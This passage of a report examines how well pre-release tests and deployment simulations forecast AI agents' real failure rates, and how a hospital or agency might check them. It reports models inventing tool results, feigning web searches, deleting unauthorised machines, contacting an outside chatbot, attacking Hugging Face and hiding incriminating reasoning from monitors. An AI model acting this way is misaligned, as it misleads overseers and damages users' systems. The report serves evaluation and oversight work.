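where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the agency's 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth about 194 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. If every run of a scenario always ends the same way, the agency really has only 100 results. The limit is then 3%, or 6,000 failures a year. A test without any failures gives the evaluator no way to estimate ρ, so somebody has to assume a value.

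Some evidence suggests that the correlation matters for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that much of the risk is often concentrated in the few requests most likely to produce a bad answer. If so, running a harmless scenario thirty more times adds very little, and an evaluator would learn more from thirty new scenarios.

When agents communicate, one agent's decision can also change what the others do, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Failures in live use can cluster too. A software update that causes the agency's agent to fail in one session may cause it to fail in hundreds of sessions that morning, so even if the agency averages 200 failures a year, most of them could happen on a single day.

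### The mix of situations

Even a large number of independent runs gives the wrong rate if the test contains a different mix of work from the office. The relation between the two is

live rate = Σ fₛ × wₛ,

where fₛ is the failure rate in situation s, wₛ is that situation's share of live use, and the sum covers all situations.

Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of ordinary tasks, but in 5% of tasks where a missing permission blocks it. If blocked tasks make up 1% of the test, the measured rate is

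0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

In an organisation where 20% of tasks run into a missing permission, the rate is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%.

The same agent fails about seven times as often in the organisation as in the test. Over 200,000 sessions, it would have 2,160 failures instead of the 298 expected from the test.

The formula also helps an evaluator decide which runs to do. If only 1% of the tasks in a 3,000-run test are blocked, the test includes 30 blocked tasks, and there is about a 21% chance that none of them fails. The evaluator would learn much more from 1,500 runs with blocked tasks and 1,500 with unblocked tasks, which should produce about 75 failures among the blocked tasks. Each organisation could then weight the two failure rates by its own shares of blocked and unblocked tasks.

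This reweighting fails if the test left out a situation altogether, because there is then no failure rate for that situation. If 2% of the agency's cases are of a kind that nobody tested, the live rate could be up to two percentage points higher than the estimate. Reweighting also fails if the categories are too broad. An expired password and a court order can both block a task, but an agent might handle one much better than the other. The 5% then holds only for organisations where the two kinds of block occur in the same proportion as in the test.

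Another assumption is that the agent fails equally often in the same situation whether or not it is being tested. The Codex comparison suggests that this can be badly wrong, since six models respected warnings more often in real use than in a roughly matched test.

The mix of cases can also change after the forecast. Staff who come to trust an agent may give it harder ones. For most types of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions, so it doesn't measure changes in use alone.

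Deliberate misuse changes how often each situation occurs more than anything else does, because attackers look for the situation in which the agent is most likely to fail. An attacker who can cause permission errors at will faces an agent that fails 5% of the time, however rare those errors are for everyone else.

### Replaying real conversations

*Deployment simulation* draws its mix of situations from real use, so the evaluator does not have to define the situations or estimate how common each one is. Williams and colleagues carried it out in five steps.

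1. They took a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they kept the conversation up to that message and removed everything after it.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, in software that resembled the real product as closely as they could manage.
3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking.
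4. They fixed the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour and counted how often it occurred in the new replies. That frequency was the forecast.
5. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast.

Because the sample is random, a situation that makes up 20% of real conversations also makes up about 20% of the simulation. The simulation also uses real contexts, which is presumably why GPT-5.2 judged real and simulated conversations to be tests at about the same rate.

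The final step, comparing the forecast with the measured rate, is unusual because most controlled tests produce a score that nobody later compares with anything. A forecast of 15 violations per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong. However, the same AI graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. If they miss half of all violations, the two numbers may match perfectly while the true rate is twice as high.

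### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases, but for GPT-5.4 they settled the forecasts before looking at the results.

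They first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts selected because they made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). The simulation was also right in all 7 of those cases.

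Thirteen cases are a small sample, and three of the existing test's six errors were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, while the real rate rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts), but this is limited evidence of their accuracy. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing common from rare misbehaviour. The previous model's rates would presumably correlate strongly too.

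Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did no better overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
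| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. But it was wrong by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled.

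The accurate forecast for violent wrongdoing is encouraging for a study of misuse, but one release earlier, for GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast a rate of 6.2 in the same category and the real rate was 24.9.

Assuming no change works well when the rate of a misbehaviour barely moves, and in many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2. But this method can never warn of a change, which is usually the reason for testing before a release. The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot know beforehand which categories will change this much, so it may be sensible to start from the old rate and investigate wherever the two forecasts differ widely.

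The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is another reason for caution. The team registered a first set before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a second set the day before anyone looked at the results. It later found and corrected errors in the data for the two rival methods. After these corrections, the simulation's rates were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts. Chance would produce a margin that large about 5% of the time, or 13% for the forecasts made before release. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

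### Where the errors came from

Forecasts can go wrong because the simulation imitates the product badly or because people use the new model differently. In the formula, the first error affects the failure rates and the second affects the shares. Williams and colleagues separated the two by using GPT-5.4 to replay conversations people had already had with it. Since those conversations reflected how people used the model, any difference between the simulated and real failure rates had to come from the imitation or from chance.

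The imitation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the imitation used different software from the real product to generate replies, and says it has since fixed this.

This helps a developer that is replacing one version of a chatbot with the next, because software is easier to fix than a change in what users want. It is less helpful to an organisation that is about to use a model for something new, because the change in use could be far larger than any in the study. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. An error of a factor of 1.5 would hardly matter to the housing agency, but a factor of 15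 or 20 could determine whether its staff can investigate every failure.

OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. These figures measure only how well the simulation imitates real use. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the real rates, because it had changed the simulation too much. Each improvement to the method therefore makes its past record weaker evidence of its current accuracy.

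### Simulating an agent's tools

Unlike a chatbot's next reply, which often depends only on the conversation, an agent's next action also depends on files, databases and websites that may have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real systems could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools.

The study used about 120,000 records of OpenAI's own staff working with Codex. The original sessions used GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 replayed the last part of each. The model imitating the tools could look up what had happened in the original session. It could also safely run many of the agent's commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool results, and read from some network services without changing anything.

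To test the realism, researchers showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The judge and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might have noticed more. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

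OpenAI could also compare a forecast from the GPT-5.6 exercise with real work. In the simulation, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI's staff used Sol, monitoring found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran destructive clean-up commands on three others instead.

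The agreement is promising, but the two measurements weren't fully independent, because some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of Sol. OpenAI also gives no figures for the monitoring and warns that the result is a poor measure of safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

Such a simulation also covers only the kinds of work in its records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were working on a hacking benchmark, and a sample of ordinary coding sessions would presumably contain no similar work. The forecast that Sol would overstep more often was correct, but nobody could have used it to predict that attack.

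### A version that outsiders can run

Developers keep their users' conversations private, so independent evaluators cannot repeat these studies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the results with the private data.

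The public conversations were out of date and often trivial. About two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a single greeting. The forecasts still correlated moderately with the real rates (r = 0.65), with an average error of about a factor of three. The replayed conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the models that wrote the original replies had never behaved that way. In a related analysis by Williams and colleagues of three models, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

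In the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as inventing tool results or promising to keep working in the background, the test's errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains hardly any work of this kind, so the test had almost no examples of the situations that matter most for an office agent. An outside evaluator could use the test to roughly estimate how often a chatbot will produce abusive text, but it would be a poor basis for judging the housing agency's agent.

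Sheahan and Carroll also used a model to judge replies from 15 models made by four developers. For the 11 models that Petri, the synthetic testing tool, had also ranked, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement might mean that everyday conversations reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. If so, both tests would be weak evidence about sabotage or deliberate deception.

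### What replayed conversations leave out

The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the API (the service through which other organisations build on OpenAI's models) and conversations with file attachments. Those are the channels and materials an agency would be most likely to use. The published accuracy figures come from members of the public chatting with ChatGPT, and may or may not hold for a caseworker's agent with access to a database. An agency that already uses a model could replay its own records with a new version, but one installing its first agent has nothing to replay until it collects some records from a limited first release.

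Tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no example about 37% of the time. Some misuse could be much rarer and still matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

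Deliberate misuse causes a further difficulty, because people who want to do harm react to what the model does. A replayed request is one that somebody wrote for the old model. If the new model refuses it, the simulation counts a success and stops, whereas a real attacker would rephrase the request and try again. Suppose that each new wording has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who tries ten wordings then succeeds with probability

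1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The failure rate would be 5% per message but 40% per determined attacker. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring about ordinary users, who make up nearly all the traffic. But an error confined to a handful of attackers would hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of conversations.

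Forecasts of dishonesty and rule-breaking also depend on graders that read the model's written reasoning, and newer models may reveal less in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding work, but that difference may therefore overstate the improvement. If, to use invented figures, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean only a quarter less serious misbehaviour. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

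### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

An evaluator can look for rare failures more efficiently by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always within a recognisable 1% of them. Within that 1%, the rate is 1 in 100,000, so a million simulated conversations of this kind should contain about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate. The method works only if the evaluator knows where to look, because failures outside the chosen 1% remain as hard to detect as before.

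Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast harmful answers that had not yet appeared. Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary between attempts, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it on the thousandth. They call the chance that a request produces the harmful output its *elicitation probability*. One refusal reveals little about this probability, but an evaluator can estimate it by collecting many answers, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. The evaluator can therefore learn which requests came closest to succeeding even from a test in which the model refused everything.

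The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of requests grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ,

where C and k are constants that the evaluator fits to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The form of the equation comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with unusually large events. In practice, it means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion each time n becomes ten times larger.

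For example, suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, it will be 2.25 for one request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the most dangerous request in the test. Someone who found that request and sent it 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

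To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of these requests and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error here, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from the whole distribution instead of its extreme end.

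However, some forecasts were very inaccurate. The average error over all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Because nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by much more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms, but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers a very large number of requests.

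Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but only a proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well for harmful choices by the model itself, such as acting to avoid being switched off, but those tests used invented multiple-choice questions. All the models tested are now old, and the results may not hold for agents that take hundreds of actions in a session.

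Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations up to a factor of about 1,000. The housing agency would need a factor of only about 67, to go from its 3,000 test runs to 200,000 sessions. A large developer would need to extrapolate much further, because its models answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody can afford to generate enough requests to check it directly.

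The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that the people sending them do not learn from their failures. An evaluator can relax these assumptions by searching for prompts that break the model. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and can miss others because the evaluator tried the wrong kind of attack.

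They also suggest that, after release, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. Each new batch of requests would update the forecast, making it less vulnerable to changes in use. But an attacker with a completely new method could still succeed before that method appeared in the data.

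## What should an organisation check before it relies on a developer's tests?

An organisation usually learns about a developer's tests from the system card that comes with a new model. The housing agency can use the card to work out which results come from conditions close to its own and which need further evidence before they apply, but not how often an agent will fail in its office.

### Matching a test to a deployment

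In this invented example, a hospital wants an agent to book appointments, write to patients and answer clerks' questions about waiting lists. According to the model's system card, the agent rarely exceeded its permissions in simulated office work. Before relying on this result, the hospital compares the tested configuration with the one it plans to use.

| | In the test | In the hospital | Match? |
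|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named version | Whatever the supplier currently offers | No |
| Harness | The developer's own | A contractor's scheduling software | No |
| Tools | Imitation email and calendar | Live email, appointments and patient records | No |
| Permissions | Dummy account, reset after each run | A senior clerk's account, which can cancel whole clinics | No |
| Safeguards | Classifiers on, staff review alerts | Same classifiers, but nobody reads the alerts | Partly |
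| Users | One scripted employee | Clerks, patients and outside clinics | No |

When the test doesn't match the hospital's setup, the hospital needs another reason to believe the result, though the agent may still be safe. Some mismatches may increase the risk and others may reduce it. The clerk's account lets a mistake do more damage than it could have done in the test, but appointment software that rejects impossible bookings may prevent some mistakes. The contractor's harness could make the agent's behaviour better or worse.

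The hospital should make this comparison separately for each result it relies on, since one card can report several configurations. A developer may measure hacking ability with the classifiers off and refusals with them on. If the hospital combines the most reassuring figures from both tests, they won't describe any configuration that was tested.

Some results will be more relevant to the hospital than others. According to OpenAI, the system cards for GPT-6.2 cover whether agents expose sensitive data, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions in realistic work environments. They also cover whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents, which matters if outside clinics use agents to write to the hospital. But OpenAI is still working to extend these tests to different harnesses and longer interactions, so the hospital probably can't tell from the cards how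 the model will behave in a contractor's software. Older results may be even less relevant, because many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

When the hospital's conditions differ from those in the developer's tests, the easiest response is often to remove the difference. The hospital can ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed and give notice of changes. It can also give the agent its own account with limited permissions and assign someone to read the alerts. It can't make its patients behave like a scripted employee, so it will need its own evidence about the effect of that difference.

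### How developers combine their evidence

A single test score is only part of what a developer knows about a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review that the model must pass before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access.

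When OpenAI's employees start using the model for practical work, its access widens to include the internet, the company's source code and its internal messaging service, Slack, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour, partly by replaying Codex sessions. Before external release, it runs more alignment tests and automated attacks, and outsiders test the most capable models. It also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed.

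A developer's internal deployment involves real work, so it can reveal failures that a sandbox would miss, as it did with the long-running model that OpenAI paused in July. OpenAI concluded from that episode that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and that developers also need live monitoring and a way to pause or roll back access. A hospital should draw the same conclusion about its own deployment, because OpenAI's internal use involves no patients and few of the rules that a hospital must follow.

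In December 2026 OpenAI also described three kinds of measurement that it uses for alignment, with limitations for each.

*Static evaluations* are fixed tasks with set criteria. They let OpenAI compare versions of a model on known failures. But models, especially newer ones, may identify the tasks as tests.

Observing training and real use covers a much wider range of tasks than controlled tests do, but the findings depend on the work the models happen to do and on what the monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't learn what the model would have done without it. Replaying past sessions makes model versions easier to compare, but implausible responses from simulated tools can let the model detect that the work isn't real.

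OpenAI's auditor agents search for failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in normal use. When they find a gap, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new static evaluation from it. OpenAI says this work is still maturing. This method also can't show how common a failure is.

These methods compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, an auditor can find a failure that no user has encountered, and monitoring can show whether it happens in practice. But OpenAI carries out all three and decides what to publish, and none of them includes the hospital's software or staff.

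Developers could also publish the argument that connects their evidence to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A full *safety case* is a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. A buyer can still ask for a modest version that states which claim each test supports and what must be true for that claim to hold in the buyer's setting.

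### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. Their initial work is on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs.

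Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI systems, is probably conducting the assessment most relevant to readers of system cards. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The review could show whether the tests support the claims OpenAI bases on them, although, according to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

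Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that talking to staff helps evaluators find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

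Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also questions the assessors' independence in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo can interview. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

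These are serious limits, but the agreements let Apollo disclose some of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess. Before publishing something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence, and it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo investigated a question and found no problem, or could not investigate it.

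Anthropic has gone further with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

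Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He was making a prediction, since METR had only just started, but his argument is a good reason to ask which parts of the company an assessment covered.

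MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts. Keeping the prompts secret should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, intentionally or otherwise. It doesn't by itself give the evaluator access to the training records or internal incidents that METR and Apollo want to examine.

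A favourable report from any of these assessors would make a developer's claims about its model more credible, but it wouldn't show the hospital what happens when the agent has a senior clerk's account.

### Evidence that only the organisation can produce

The hospital can start by testing the agent in a copy of its systems that contains invented patients. The agent gets the same harness and permissions it would have in live use, and the hospital adds decoy records and credentials. A decoy credential is a password that no legitimate task requires, and the account it opens can do nothing except raise an alarm. If the agent logs in with it, the hospital learns that the agent will use access it was never given, and can check whether its logs recorded the login.

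Before the test, someone should try to reach the internet and the live patient system from inside the copy. The faulty test environments of 2026 are a good reason not to rely on a supplier's assurance that there is no connection. Testing in the copy can reveal excessive permissions, poor logging and mistakes in the contractor's harness, but it will probably miss problems that develop over months. The agent may also recognise that the patients are invented.

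A trial of insider misuse can use the same copy. The hospital asks some clerks to try to misuse the agent, for example to find a former partner's address or move a friend up the waiting list. The clerks have ordinary accounts and several days, so they can split a request into harmless-looking parts. They should also try the same things without the agent. A clerk who can already open any patient's record may gain nothing by asking the agent for an address, in which case the hospital's main problem is the clerk's access.

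The hospital should also check whether anyone notices the misuse. Supervisors who know which requests are part of the trial will catch more than they would on an ordinary day, so the organisers could mix the trial's records with routine ones. Even with this precaution, volunteers have permission to misbehave and no real motive. The organisers can use the trial to find easy routes to misuse, but they can't use it to estimate how many employees would take them or how patient a determined employee would be.

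In a read-only pilot, the agent works with real records but cannot change them or send anything. It proposes a booking or drafts a letter, and a clerk decides what to do with it. The hospital can then see which tasks arise, how often a missing permission blocks the agent, and where its proposals differ from what experienced staff do. The hospital could also replay the tasks recorded in the pilot when the supplier offers a new version.

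Read-only access still carries some risk, because an agent can put one patient's details into a letter meant for another. The pilot also shows little about what happens after an action. If the agent cancelled an appointment, another system might fill the slot within seconds, and the hospital would see this only after letting the agent make a cancellation. The clerks may also check drafts less carefully once they have approved a few hundred good ones.

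The next step is to let the agent take a few kinds of action, starting with those that are easy to undo. It might at first be allowed only to book appointments for one clinic, later to move them, and only much later to cancel them. At each stage the hospital should limit how many actions the agent can take in an hour, so that an error affects only a few patients before someone notices.

The hospital should also decide beforehand what will stop the expansion. Some events, such as an attempt to alter the logs, should stop it the first time they happen. For lesser errors, the hospital could set a limit. Suppose it can tolerate one wrong booking in 1,000 and decides to pause if it finds three or more in the first 500. If errors are independent, an agent that gets one booking in 1,000 wrong would trigger the pause about 1.4% of the time, while an agent that gets one in 100 wrong would trigger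 it about 88% of the time.

If an organisation doesn't set an error limit in advance, staff who want the project to succeed can explain away each error as it comes. But a limit gives much less protection against rare failures. By the rule of three, even 500 bookings without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, and catastrophic errors could be far rarer than that.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI managed to question an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A hospital would need a similar switch and a named person on each shift with the authority to use it. It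 should practise using the switch and make sure clerks can book appointments by hand while the agent is off.

A clean record at one stage is evidence of how the agent behaves with the permissions it had then. The hospital should repeat any tests whose results could change when it adds a permission or the supplier changes the model.

### What the law requires

The table shows the main duties and pledges as of December 2026.

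| Source | Binding? | Who has to act | Main demand | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | Developers | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No | Developers that sign | Detailed methods for meeting those duties | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Developers and deployers | Monitoring, logs, human oversight, incident reports | December 2027 or August 2028 |
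| California frontier AI law | Yes | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent compliance audits | From January 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Companies that signed | Outside auditors or evaluators | Signed September 2026 |

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a first incident report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

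Developers can base their assessments on more than test scores. OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its internal approach to the EU code and the California law, also draws on monitoring after release, experience with other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber attack, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It says its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

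The duties that apply most directly to a hospital or housing agency are those for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system has to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It also has to report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

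An agent that helps to prioritise emergency patients, or to decide who is eligible for public healthcare or benefits, would probably count as high-risk, while one that only books appointments probably would not. The housing agency could therefore have more duties than the hospital, even if both use the same model. Data protection law and medical confidentiality apply to both, whatever the category.

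US state laws concern developers more than the organisations that use their models. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but does not require an independent audit. The state is also suing OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

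Illinois will require independent audits and published summaries, but only from 2028. A compliance audit may also be of limited use to a buyer, because a developer can follow its safety procedures and still have tests that poorly predict how an agent will behave in a hospital.

For now, outside assessment depends mostly on pledges and private agreements. OpenAI says its assessors support its commitments under the White House Accord, and Anthropic also mentions the accord when describing its own assessors. Neither statement gives customers a right to see what the assessors found, so an organisation that wants that right needs to get it in a contract.

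### What to put in a contract

A test result can also become doubtful after the buyer has relied on it. Irregular, whose environment gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic an unintended route to the internet, later said that its customers' public disclosures all traced to the same problem in one evaluation scenario. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that ordinary testing contracts are poorly suited to this. Such contracts usually require notice if something goes wrong in the customer's own test, but the fault may be discovered during another customer's test.

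The commentary recommends that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run. The record would identify the version of the harness or environment, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard configuration, and the retained evidence. It would also show whether the customer shared the environment with others. A statement that "the environment is isolated" cannot replace the record, which is meant to help when such a statement turns out to be false.

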